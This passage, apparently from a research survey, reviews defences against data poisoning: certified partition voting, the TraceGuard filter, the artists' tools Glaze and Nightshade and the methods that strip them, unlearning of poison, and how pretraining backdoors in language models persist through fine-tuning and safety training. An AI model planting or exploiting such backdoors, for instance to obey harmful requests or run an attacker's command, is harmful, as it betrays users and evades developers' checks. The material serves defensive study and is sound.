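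The size of the guarantee depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 insertions or deletions. The figure was 20 on German traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10. Models trained on small slices of a harder dataset make more mistakes and disagree more often, so the vote margins shrink. If an attacker can change only labels, every model can learn from the full set of unlabelled pictures. A variant of the method that uses this tolerates more than 300 changed labels on CIFAR-10.

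Training many models need not take longer than training one, because each sees less data and can be smaller. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared a single network with 16 narrower ones on 1.28 million downsized ImageNet pictures. Total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9. But classifying 50,000 pictures took longer, at 119 seconds instead of 15 in one setting and 78 instead of 14 in another.

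For a large language model, the main drawback of dividing the training data among voting models is the loss of ability. To guarantee an answer against 250 inserted documents, a developer needs a margin of about 500 votes, which requires at least 500 models even if they all give the same answer. If the developer divided the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the 250-document study, each model would get 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion, and combining the votes of 500 such weak models would not match the ability of one strong model. To keep each model as capable as the original, the developer would have to train 500 full-size models on 130 trillion tokens in total, then run all of them to answer each question.

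The guarantee is also less useful for written answers than for labels. The models could vote on each next word, but a long answer would involve hundreds of votes, and an attacker might need to change only the one with the narrowest margin.

Wang and Feizi suggest that the number of models a developer can use without losing much accuracy is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples needed to learn the task. This ratio is large for handwritten digits. For a general language model it is probably close to one, since developers use most of the good text they can find and the model still benefits from the extra data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence can tolerate. Partition voting comes within a constant factor of this limit when it uses the most data-efficient learning method, so other defences are unlikely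 to do much better if the conjecture is right.

### TraceGuard

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) returns to detection with a different assumption, that a small set of poisoned examples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction. The examples must therefore share something, such as a phrase or a link between one kind of picture and one kind of text, and an attacker can't remove every shared element without weakening the attack. TraceGuard looks for these shared patterns in collections of paired images and text.

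It does so before training, which avoids the main expense of spectral signatures. Existing public models convert every image and every text into a representation. TraceGuard then finds each example's ten nearest neighbours by image and measures how closely their texts match its own:

S(i) = (1/10) × Σ sim(textᵢ, textⱼ)

The sum runs over the ten neighbours j. A low value means that similar pictures come with different texts. TraceGuard makes the same comparison in the other direction, starting from the text, and calculates four more measures:

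- whether moving from image neighbours to text neighbours leads to the same examples as moving in the opposite order
- how much the similarity between an example and its neighbours drops from one medium to the other
- how often the most common phrase in the example's text occurs across the whole collection
- how much better the text would match those of its image neighbours with one phrase deleted

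No single measure works for every attack, so the program combines the six into five rankings and counts how many of them place each example in the top 10 per cent. It uses these counts to decide how much to remove, so the defender doesn't have to guess the amount of poison. For each possible cutoff, it multiplies the suspicious set's share of the data by (c − 2), where c is the average count inside the set minus the average count outside it. If the top 5 per cent has a c of 4, the result is 0.10. If the top 20 per cent has a c of 2.2, the result is 0.04, so the program chooses the smaller set. It then looks for phrases that are common within the set but rare elsewhere, and can use them to add examples it missed and drop ones that don't fit.

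The team tested TraceGuard against 19 attack configurations. Eight involved training models to match images with text, nine involved fine-tuning models that answer questions about images, and two tested poison for image encoders. On average, TraceGuard removed 98.4 per cent of the poison and kept 94.6 per cent of the clean data. The next-best filter at removing poison caught 46.9 per cent of it and kept 77.0 per cent of the clean data. TraceGuard removed at least 90 per cent of the poison in every configuration, but in one it also discarded 16 per cent of the clean examples.

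When models were trained on data filtered by TraceGuard, the attack succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time in 13 of the 19 configurations and at most 10 per cent of the time in 17. One of the 13 is weak evidence, because that attack succeeded only 0.02 per cent of the time before filtering. In one test, the team instead removed an equal number of random examples, to check that the benefit didn't come just from using less data. The attack still succeeded more than 87 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent after TraceGuard.

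Detecting most of the poison did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91 per cent of the poison in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, yet the attack's success rate rose from 93.1 to 94.0 per cent. In a separate test, deleting only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left the attack working 79 per cent of the time, while deleting all the poison cut this to 1.6 per cent. The remaining tenth of the poison was enough to keep the attack working, much as in the backdoor experiments, where the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share.

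Li, Xiao and colleagues also report several failures from their stress tests. They varied the share of poison for one attack, and TraceGuard missed it at all four non-zero rates below 5 per cent. This is probably the most serious limit for web-scale data, since 250 poisoned documents in a large corpus are thousands of times rarer than that. The slowest steps have been timed on collections of up to about 600,000 examples, far smaller than a pretraining corpus. Results depended on which public models supplied the representations, and recovery was incomplete when a collection contained several attacks at once.

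TraceGuard also removes data that isn't poisoned. It discarded 5 to 10 per cent of the data in clean collections from a single source and 20 per cent of the data in a clean collection from mixed sources. This is to be expected from the argument about hats and tennis balls, because ordinary captions repeat phrases too. The team warns against treating removal as proof that a contributor acted maliciously.

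TraceGuard had mixed results in tests with adaptive attackers. In one case, the attacker's changes to the poison cut TraceGuard's recall to 1 per cent but also reduced the attack's success rate without any defence from 87.4 to 8.1 per cent, which supports the idea that hiding the shared pattern weakens the attack. In another case, recall fell to 12.7 per cent, and the altered examples that TraceGuard missed were still effective enough to raise the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6 to 16.5 per cent.

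### Detection in text and code

Researchers have also applied these methods to text and code, with less encouraging results in some recent tests. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that attacks on code models could succeed every time with a poisoning rate of only 1 per cent, and adapted the spectral signature method to these models.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tried several anomaly detectors and data filters on poisoned question-and-answer data of the kind that developers collect from the public. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned:

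F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best detector tested scored 0.378, where a perfect detector scores 1, and missed most of the poisoned examples. A detector with that score and equal precision and recall would miss about 62 per cent of the poisoned examples, and about 62 per cent of the examples it flagged would be clean.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues tested a poison against eleven data-level defences, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, and it survived all of them. They advise developers to add provenance checks and audits of the trained model.

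## Glaze, Nightshade and the tools that remove their changes to images

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs from the University of Chicago that artists can run on their pictures before posting them online. Both make small changes that people barely notice but that mislead an image generator trained on the altered pictures. Glaze is meant to stop a model from learning an artist's style, and Nightshade to teach it something false, such as that cars look like cows. Since October 2023, several teams have published ways to detect or remove these changes.

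### How Glaze disguises a style

Ben Zhao's laboratory began work on Glaze in December 2022, according to University of Chicago Magazine, after an email from Kim Van Deun, a digital fantasy artist. She had heard about the group's earlier tool against unlawful facial recognition and, like many artists, was worried about style mimicry. A mimic fine-tunes an open image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, on one artist's pictures so that it produces new ones in the same style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that this can take as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

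Image generators of this kind don't work directly on pixels. An encoder first turns the picture into a numerical representation of what it shows and how it looks. Glaze chooses a style very different from the artist's, perhaps cubism for an impressionist, and has existing software repaint the picture in that style. It then searches for a small change δ to the original that brings its representation close to that of the repainted copy:

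minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(Ω(x, T))‖, subject to LPIPS(x + δ, x) < p

Here x is the artwork, E is the encoder and Ω(x, T) is the copy repainted in style T. LPIPS is a standard estimate of how different two pictures look to a person, and p is the largest difference allowed. This limit prevents the program from returning the cubist copy itself, so people still see an impressionist painting, while the encoder produces numbers closer to those of a cubist one. A model fine-tuned on enough of these pictures associates the artist with the wrong style.

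Shan and colleagues judged success mainly by surveying 1,156 people from the art community, since people disagree about what counts as copying a style. With p set to 0.05, they reported that Glaze disrupted mimicry more than 92 per cent of the time under normal conditions and more than 85 per cent of the time against the countermeasures they tried. About 92 per cent of the artists surveyed found the changes small enough not to spoil the work. Even when an artist had treated only a quarter of their online pictures, 87.2 per cent rated the protection as successful. This matters because most artists already had years of unprotected work on the web.

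### How Nightshade corrupts a concept

Glaze protects one artist from someone who fine-tunes a model on that artist's work. Nightshade is aimed at developers who train general models on scraped pictures, and it affects everyone who uses the resulting model. Shan, Ding and colleagues published the method in *Nightshade* in October 2023.

Nightshade exploits what its developers call concept sparsity, which means that only a small part of even an enormous training set concerns any one subject. They examined LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures. For more than 92 per cent of the concepts they counted, the relevant word appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000 pictures (0.04 per cent). An attacker who wants to corrupt one concept therefore has to compete only with the clean pictures of that concept and closely related ones.

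In their experiments, pictures with plainly false captions could corrupt a concept, but this took 500 to 1,000 of them and a filter could easily spot the mismatch. Nightshade's pictures look normal and match their captions, while their representations resemble those of a different subject. With these, the team reported the following results on SDXL, then the newest version of Stable Diffusion:

- Fifty pictures had a high probability of making the model draw a cow whenever someone asked for a car.
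- Fewer than 100 could completely control what the model produced for a given prompt.
- The damage spread to related ideas. Poisoning "fantasy art" also affected "dragon" and the name of the fantasy artist Michael Whelan.
- After 250 separate attacks on different prompts, the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures of anything. This is a count of attacks, each with its own set of pictures, so it isn't comparable to the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments.

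A hundred poisoned pictures can outweigh the clean ones even though "dog" alone accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the training data, or 600,000 pictures in a set of this size. Shan and colleagues explain that ordinary pictures of a subject vary so much that their effects partly cancel out, whereas the poisoned ones all push the model in the same direction. The training set-up probably matters too, because developers often update an existing model on newly collected pictures, and poison can make up a larger share of an update than of the original training data. The results are three years old and don't show how many pictures it would take to affect a current generator.

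The Week's *Nightshade* reported more than 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in its first five days. By 2025, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times, according to the website of LightShed, a project to defeat both tools.

### IMPRESS and the dispute over how to measure success

Cao, Wang and colleagues published *IMPRESS*, the first removal method designed for style protections, in October 2023, eight months after the Glaze paper. They noticed that an ordinary picture comes back almost unchanged after passing through a generator's encoder and then its decoder, which turns representations back into pictures. A Monet treated with Glaze came back noticeably different, because Glaze had shifted its representation towards another style.

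IMPRESS therefore looks for a picture x that stays the same on this round trip and still resembles the protected one:

minimise ‖x − D(E(x))‖² + α × max(LPIPS(x, x′) − Δ, 0)

D is the decoder and x′ is the protected picture. The first term measures how much encoding and decoding changes x. The second adds a penalty, weighted by α, if the visible difference between x and x′ exceeds Δ. Glaze uses the same measure of visible difference to hide its changes, and IMPRESS uses it to avoid spoiling the picture while undoing them.

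Cao and colleagues tested IMPRESS by fine-tuning models on original, protected and cleaned pictures, then checking how often an automatic classifier placed the artist's genre among its top three guesses for the images these models generated. It did so 90.8 per cent of the time for models trained on the originals, about 42 per cent for those trained on protected pictures, and 87.0 per cent for those trained on cleaned ones. They also built a version of Glaze designed to leave no trace on the round trip, but IMPRESS still brought accuracy back to about 82 per cent.

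Glaze's developers replied within two months in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They objected that Cao and colleagues had concentrated on famous painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the generator had already learned in pretraining. The IMPRESS team had shared its code with them before publication, and when they ran it on work by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Van Deun, the resulting images had obvious flaws. IMPRESS also did badly on smooth, realistic painting, and it blurred pictures that had never been protected.

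The reply was probably right about the classifier. A program that only names genres still labels a badly damaged cubist picture as cubist, so a high score doesn't mean the forgery is good. But the original Glaze results relied partly on the same kind of score, and the developers say they stopped using it only in October 2023. Their evidence against IMPRESS was a set of sample pictures without success rates, so it didn't show how well IMPRESS worked on living artists' art in general.

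### Simple purification

In June 2024, Hönig, Rando and colleagues published a larger test in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tried to defeat Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, mostly with software that already existed when those tools came out. The study did not include Nightshade.

Hönig and colleagues' most effective method, Noisy Upscaling, adds random noise to a protected picture and then runs it through a program that enlarges and sharpens images. Glaze's developers had tested a similar method that used file compression instead of noise, and found that their protection held. Hönig and colleagues found that the enlarging program exaggerated the marks left by compression. But its creators had trained it on noisy pictures, so it was good at removing noise, and it removed much of the protection along with the noise.

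The team used ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. For each artist, they fine-tuned a model on 18 protected pictures and generated images for ten prompts. Five people compared each image with one from a model trained on the artist's unprotected work. The success rate for each artist was the share of these 50 judgements that favoured the model trained on protected pictures. A rate of 50 per cent would mean the protection made no difference, and zero would mean it spoiled the imitation every time.

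Even when no one tried to remove it, Glaze protected art less well than its developers had claimed. With an ordinary fine-tuning script, 30 per cent of judgements favoured images from a model trained on protected work, whereas the original Glaze evaluation implied 10 per cent at most. The two teams compared their scripts and found only small differences. This is a serious weakness, because an artist cannot control which script a forger uses.

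Noisy Upscaling raised the median for Glaze to 40 per cent, which means people still preferred the imitation from unprotected art somewhat more often and Glaze retained a small effect. Across the three tools, Noisy Upscaling worked about equally well on contemporary artists (43.5 per cent) and historical ones (42.2 per cent), so the main objection to IMPRESS does not apply to it. Hönig and colleagues describe the best results as indistinguishable, but those results use whichever of four removal methods human judges preferred for each image. A patient forger could realistically choose this way, but the comparison is between four attempts on protected art and one on unprotected art.

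The judges were crowd workers, and Glaze's developers have argued that such people often lack the expertise to assess art. Hönig and colleagues had wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to help expose the tools' weaknesses. The researchers reply that most of an artist's customers are not artists either. If ordinary buyers accept the imitation, the artist can lose work.

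Version 2.0 of both Glaze and Mist came out after the user study ended, and the same methods still worked against them. Hönig and colleagues told the developers about their results before publishing, and Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which protects against the specific methods in the paper.

### LightShed

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, describes the first of these methods to include Nightshade. The team came from Cambridge, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Texas at San Antonio. Unlike the earlier methods, LightShed learns from examples. Anyone can make as many pairs of clean and poisoned images as they want by running the protection tools on ordinary pictures.

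*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the steps that follow:

1. A neural network learns to ignore what the picture shows and reproduce only the changes that the tool made, as a separate map.
2. For a new image, the program calculates the entropy of this map, a measure of how varied its values are.
3. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program flags the image as protected.
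4. It subtracts the map from the image to recover something close to the original.

Entropy here is H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of the map that has value k. A blank map has an entropy of zero, and one with four equally common values has an entropy of two. The threshold presumably works because a clean picture contains little for the network to reproduce, so its map is nearly blank. Unlike spectral signatures, this method doesn't require training a model on the poisoned dataset first.

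Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98 per cent of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged no clean ones. At that rate, one poisoned image in 5,000 goes undetected, so artists would have to post about 250,000 to get the 50 for the car-and-cow attack past the detector.

If a detector flags none of n clean images, its true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. With 10,000 clean test images, that would be 0.03 per cent, or 1.5 million pictures in a collection of five billion. A developer could easily do without that many. The high recall is less likely to hold up in practice, because it was measured on the version of Nightshade that existed at the time, and a new version could leave a different pattern.

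The team also reports that a single LightShed model can recognise images from several protection tools. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* suggests that this is possible because the changes these tools make are fairly regular and resemble one another, so learning some of them helps a network recognise the others. It also suggests that future tools should make less regular changes.

### General image models as removal tools

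The newest removal methods don't require knowing which protection was used. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected images to ordinary image-editing models with an instruction such as "Denoise the image". They tested six protection schemes, including Mist and several kinds of watermark, but not Glaze or Nightshade. The approach weakened all six and usually beat removal methods designed for a particular scheme.

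A comparison by Pleimling and colleagues casts doubt on how well LightShed generalises. They protected pictures of cats with Mist, cleaned them in different ways and used the results to teach a generator what a cat looks like. In more than 85 per cent of cases, people preferred the pictures the generator made after learning from unprotected images to those it made after learning from images cleaned by LightShed, even though the LightShed team had trained this version on Mist. Murtuza Jadliwala is an author of both papers, so the criticism doesn't come only from rivals. The study was small, with 15 participants in its main part, and it didn't measure LightShed's ability to detect Nightshade.

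OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator did much better. Participants rated more than 80 per cent of the pictures based on its cleaned images as more fitting than those based on unprotected ones. This result matters less for artists than it seems to, because a good generator may redraw a cat more attractively without preserving anyone's style.

A further experiment tested whether examples from a released tool still help to remove its protection. The tool, UnGANable, alters photographs of faces to stop deepfake software from manipulating them. An off-the-shelf model restored 63.7 per cent of the faces well enough for the software to reproduce the person's identity. Fine-tuning that model on pairs of protected and unprotected pictures raised this to 69.7 per cent, but a newer general model reached 77.8 per cent without any such pairs.

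Knowing the cleaning method in advance barely improved protection. Pleimling and colleagues put their own cleaning model inside UnGANable so that it could search for changes that would survive cleaning, but only about three of 17 pictures stayed protected. They think changes to an image's broad, smooth features may last longer than fine noise, but the watermark they tested that works this way failed when they cropped 0.7 per cent of the picture.

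*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) also tested a cleaner, called EditorClean, on six protections against AI image editing and found that it largely neutralised them. Designers now routinely test their protections against removal. *I2V-DETACH* (October 2026), a method for preventing people from turning pictures into videos without permission, was tested against compression, added noise and two purification programs, but not against a general image-editing model, which Pleimling and colleagues had urged designers to use as a benchmark.

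### What prompted the removal papers

The four main removal papers give different reasons for the work, and their authors used the protection tools in different ways:

| Paper | Date | Stated reason for the work | Use of the protection tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | October 2023 | Nobody had tested systematically whether the protections could withstand removal | Rebuilt Glaze from its paper |
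| Hönig and colleagues | June 2024 | Publicity and over a million downloads might give artists false confidence | Ran the released Glaze program to make test pictures |
| Foerster and colleagues | August 2025 | To show the limits of widely used protections | Used public tools to make training examples |
| Pleimling and colleagues | February 2026 | To show that removal no longer needs specialised methods | Used public code for testing, and for training in a side experiment |

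None of the researchers says outright that the release of Glaze or Nightshade caused their research. Hönig and colleagues come closest, since they repeatedly mention the tools' popularity and what artists might wrongly believe about them. Cao and colleagues seem to have been responding to the published method, since they worked from the April 2023 version of the Glaze paper and didn't need the program.

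LightShed is the clearest case of published poison supplying the material for its own removal. According to its abstract, the method exploits the wide availability of the tools. Hönig and colleagues relied less on the released program. They used it to measure Glaze's protection and did not need to train a detector. Glaze's code was not public and its developers were unable to share it, so the team ran the Windows version without knowing how it worked inside.

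Much of the technique is also older than Glaze. DiffPure, one of the four methods Hönig and colleagues tested, was developed in 2022 to protect image classifiers from misleading inputs. Hönig and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper which argued that protection like Glaze's would fail against facial recognition for the same reason they give for art.

All four teams present their work as a way to warn users or encourage better protection. In a University of Cambridge press release, Hanna Foerster called for "more resilient, artist-centred protection strategies" and said creators needed to know they were still at risk. The LightShed team shares its code only with people who request it for research, while Pleimling and colleagues have put theirs online.

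There seems to be no public evidence that an AI company uses any of these methods to clean its training data. Nicholas Carlini worked at Google DeepMind when he co-wrote the paper with Hönig, and a Google research award partly funded the work of Pleimling and colleagues, but neither connection shows that Google adopted the results. A company that cleaned protected pictures would have good reason to keep quiet about it, given the lawsuits over training data.

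### Whether temporary protection is worth having

The Nightshade team doesn't claim that its tool will work forever. Its stated goal, quoted by DailyAI, is "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until licensing becomes a realistic alternative. Zhao told a University of Chicago podcast that Nightshade gives "a little bit of teeth to copyright". On this view, having to build, run and update a detector already adds to a developer's cost of ignoring artists' wishes.

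Screening a training collection may take little computing once someone has published a good detector. A detector that checked 100 pictures a second on one processor would need about 580 days for five billion pictures, but only 14 hours on 1,000 processors. The legal risk of cleaning pictures could matter more. In their reply to IMPRESS, Shan and colleagues pointed to section 1201 of the US copyright law, which prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to protected works. They called it an open question whether this covers Glaze. If it does, a developer would be safer discarding protected pictures than cleaning them, and a reliable detector would make Nightshade an effective way to opt out of training.

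Critics object that artists cannot update the protection on a picture once someone has copied it. Hönig and colleagues argue that this puts artists at a permanent disadvantage, because they have to choose a protection now, while a forger can keep the file and wait for a better removal method. Posting a newly protected version doesn't help if the old one is still in an archive. Gautam Kamath, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, told Scientific American that these "are not future-proof tools."

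They also worry that weak protection can do harm, because it may persuade artists to post work they would otherwise have kept offline. But staying offline can hurt artists too. In the Glaze survey, Shan and colleagues found that 53 per cent of the artists who posted their work online had reduced their online presence because of AI mimicry, or expected to, and 55 per cent of that group thought doing so would significantly hurt their careers. For artists who have to advertise anyway, imperfect protection may be better than none, provided they know how weak it is.

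The critics' argument is stronger against Glaze than against Nightshade. An artist may use the same style for decades, and a mimic needs only about 20 pictures, so a removal method that appears in five years can still allow most of the damage Glaze was meant to prevent. Nightshade only has to work when a developer trains a model. If it spoils a training run, a later removal method can't recover the time and money spent, although it does let the developer use the same pictures in the next run.

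## Removing poison after a model has been trained

A developer who discovers poison only after training a model can delete it from the data and train a new model from scratch. The deleted examples cannot affect the new model, but the developer has to know which examples to delete and pay for the whole training run again, however little poison there was. For instance, removing the 420,000 poisoned tokens from the training data of the largest model in the 250-document study would mean repeating training on 260 billion tokens.

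Unlearning methods are meant to achieve the same result with much less computation, by changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the chosen examples. Researchers developed these methods mainly for privacy, because laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation can require a company to delete someone's personal data. Researchers often mention removing poison as another use.

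### Eight unlearning methods against known poison

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested whether eight unlearning methods could remove poison from trained models. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples, which a real developer would rarely have, and up to 10 per cent of the computing used in the original training. They call this budget quite generous, since a tenth of the cost of training a large model is still a lot of money. Even so, none of the methods removed every kind of poison.

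Most of these methods build on two simple procedures. Training reduces a model's loss, a measure of its error, by repeatedly moving the weights θ against the gradient g, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent on the good examples simply continues this training without the poison:

θ ← θ − η × g(good examples)

Gradient ascent on the bad examples runs training backwards, so that the model gets worse at them:

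θ ← θ + η × g(bad examples)

Here η is the learning rate. Suppose a model has a single weight w, nine clean examples that each have a loss of (w − 1)², and one poisoned example with a loss of (w − 3)². Training on all ten gives w = 1.2, while retraining without the poison would give 1. With η = 0.1, descent on the clean examples moves w to 1.16 and then 1.13, approaching 1 in smaller and smaller steps. Ascent on the poisoned example moves w to 0.84, then 0.41, then −0.11. It passes 1 at the first step and then takes larger and larger steps, because the loss on the poisoned example has no upper limit. Ascent can therefore ruin a model unless the developer stops it at the right moment.

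Gradient descent on clean data can also fail to remove poison. Suppose the model has a second weight that affects its output only when a trigger is present. No clean example contains the trigger, so the gradient for that weight is zero, and no amount of further training on clean data changes its poisoned value.

The other methods are variations on these procedures or work on selected parts of the model. One adds random noise to gradient descent, and another, NegGrad+, combines gradient descent with gradient ascent. Two change only the last few layers, one by training them further and the other by retraining them from scratch. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to imitate the original on good examples and differ from it on bad ones. Selective Synaptic Dampening shrinks the weights that matter most to the bad examples.

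The team used two models: an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2, an older language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive. In the main tests they poisoned 1.5 per cent of the training data. The table gives the classifier's percentage accuracy after an attack meant to reduce its overall performance. A model retrained without the poison scored 89.2.

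| Method | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,250 poisoned pictures |
|---|---:|---:|
| No unlearning | 81.7 | 69.6 |
| Descent on good examples | 87.7 | 86.7 |
| SCRUB | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Last layers trained further | 71.2 | 63.8 |
| Last layers retrained | 49.9 | 43.3 |
| Ascent on bad examples | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Gradient descent repaired most of the damage from this attack. Gradient ascent left the model guessing at random among ten categories, and both methods that worked on the last layers made the damage worse. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely fails against this attack, but by their figures it recovered most of the lost accuracy.

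No method did as well against poison with a narrower aim. In one attack, small changes to correctly labelled training pictures made the classifier misread one particular test picture. Descent largely failed to remove this effect. Ascent reduced it somewhat, but lowered general accuracy by well over 10 percentage points. In GPT-2, retraining the last layers destroyed the model's ability to answer normally, while a planted backdoor that responded to a trigger word still worked every time.

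The team also invented a harmless poison for testing whether any trace of an example remains. They added random noise ξ of standard deviation ε to some training examples and kept a record of it. Afterwards they calculated

I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

where g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the clean version of the example. If the model has never seen the noise, I averages zero. They set the test to give a false alarm for 1 per cent of fresh noise, and it then recognised 2.8 per cent of the noise in the poisoned image classifier. Perfect unlearning would bring this down to 1 per cent. Descent with added noise got it to 1.5 per cent with a small loss of accuracy, and ascent got it to 1.8 per cent while accuracy fell from about 90 to 62 per cent.

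Most of the same methods appeared to have worked when judged by a standard privacy test, which uses a model's loss to infer whether an example was in its training data. A company that relied on that test could wrongly conclude that it had removed the data. That mistake would matter more for privacy than for security, because the leftover noise doesn't make the model do anything harmful.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. The first is that poison moves a model's weights further than the same number of clean examples would, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. The second is that poison moves the weights in directions that clean data hardly affects, much like the trigger weight described above. They tested both ideas on far simpler models, where they could calculate the ideal result. The evidence for the second idea comes from poison meant to lower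 general accuracy. Descent repaired that kind of poison fairly well in the real classifier, so the second idea may not explain the other failures.

A later benchmark, *MUBox* (2025), also found that results depend heavily on the type of attack and its settings. When the poison consisted of pictures with false labels, a method that pushes many of the model's weights to zero best balanced removing the poison with keeping the model accurate. *MUBox*, too, assumed that the developer had already found the poison.

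### When only part of the poison is known

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) dropped the assumption that the developer has identified every poisoned example. In its tests, the developer has identified only a fraction α and wants to remove the effect of all of them.

Retraining is not a reliable remedy when the developer has found only some of the poison, because the rest is still in the data. In one experiment, 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 1 per cent of the training set, were given a small white patch and the same false label. Retraining without the known poison did not weaken the backdoor until the developer had found at least 80 per cent of the poisoned pictures, so around 100 remaining pictures were enough to plant it again. A developer who retrains, like one who filters before training, must therefore get the number of poisoned examples below a threshold.

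Selective Synaptic Dampening did much better in this test. It estimates how important each weight is to the known poison and to the rest of the data, and divides one by the other. If the ratio exceeds a chosen cutoff, the method shrinks the weight:

new weight = old weight × min(λ × importance to the rest / importance to the poison, 1)

The developer chooses the constant λ, and if λ is 1, a weight that matters 800 times as much to the poison as to the rest of the data shrinks to 1/800 of its value. The method removed the backdoor when the developer had identified only 10 per cent of the poison. It probably worked because a few weights linked the patch to the false label, and a small sample was enough to find them.

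This lowered accuracy on unaffected pictures by about nine percentage points, and the method failed completely when Goel and colleagues instead swapped the labels of many cats and dogs, which confuses the model about two whole categories. No small set of weights was responsible for this confusion, so there was nothing to shrink without harming the rest of the model. The importance ratios were below 200, whereas the backdoor had produced some of around 800. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the method also failed against their attacks, even with a full list of the poison, which they attributed to their attacks being more adversarial than a visible patch.

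The version in *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024), which copes better with outliers, lowered the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 percentage points.

Goel and colleagues assume that the known examples are a random sample of all the poison. A developer could get such a sample by carefully inspecting a random part of the data, but this would be very hard for web text. To find a tenth of 250 poisoned documents this way, a developer would have to inspect a tenth of the corpus, or about 15 million documents for the largest model in the 250-document study. A developer who uses a filter instead will mostly find the poison that is easiest to detect, and a method that learns from those examples may miss the rest. The team also did not test attackers who design their poison to resist unlearning.

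More recent work on language models tries to remove backdoors without a list of poisoned examples. *Lethe* (2025) tries to dilute the backdoor with clean knowledge. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) adds a known backdoor and uses the internal mechanisms it shares with the unknown one to remove both. If different backdoors do share mechanisms, the developer wouldn't have to find the original poison, but an attacker who knew about the method could look for a backdoor that works differently.

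### Unlearning during training

A developer who suspects poison can also try to neutralise it during training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) aims to train a clean model directly on poisoned data. It relies on the observation that image classifiers learn many backdoors unusually fast, because a fixed patch that always appears with the same label is much easier to learn than what a bird looks like.

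Early in training, the method pushes the loss on a picture back up whenever it falls below a set floor. Ordinary pictures stay near the floor, but the model learns many of the poisoned ones so quickly that their loss drops well below it anyway. The method isolates the pictures with the lowest loss and continues training on the rest. Finally, it trains the model to lower the loss on the remaining pictures and raise it on the isolated ones, to break the link between the trigger and the label. It doesn't have to isolate all the poison, because every poisoned picture contains the same trigger.

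Researchers disagree about how generally networks learn poisoned pictures faster than clean ones. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* cites an earlier study in which networks were more accurate on clean pictures early in training, and argues that this held only for simple attacks. Some clean pictures are also very easy to learn, so a low loss doesn't prove that a picture is poisoned.

The method would be difficult to apply to pretraining because it relies on how the loss on each picture changes as the network sees it repeatedly, while a large language model may see most documents only once. Some poison would also not have a low loss. For example, the random tokens in the 250-document study's poison would keep its loss high even after the model had learned the backdoor.

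### What later training leaves behind

The training stages that follow pretraining might remove poison without any special effort. Hu and colleagues point out that someone who can only publish web pages has no access to the data used in these later stages. Such an attacker's poison has to survive whatever the developer does next.

*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2024) was the first study to test whether poison added during a language model's pretraining survives fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks, which trained models to express false beliefs and preferences, produce gibberish, obey harmful requests or reveal their instructions. When 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data was poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. The gibberish attack persisted even at 0.001 per cent, or one token in 100,000.

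Newer results are mixed. Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakened a backdoor, and Graf and colleagues found that planted brand preferences mostly faded after fine-tuning. But the backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's command survived the whole process of turning a pretrained model into an agent, at least at high doses of poison.

The difference may arise because a preference shows up in ordinary answers, so ordinary training data can contradict it, while a backdoor stays inactive unless someone uses the trigger. This can't be the full explanation, because planted beliefs also persisted in the 2024 study. Still, developers shouldn't rely on later training to remove a backdoor. In earlier work, Anthropic found that backdoors planted through fine-tuning survived several kinds of safety training, and that adversarial training, one of these, made them harder to detect.

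### Recovering a trigger from a finished model

Many companies build on models that someone else trained, and can't inspect the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an ordinary malware scanner can find malicious code in a model's files, but a backdoor is part of the weights. Several teams have therefore built scanners that look for a backdoor in a finished model and try to work out its trigger.

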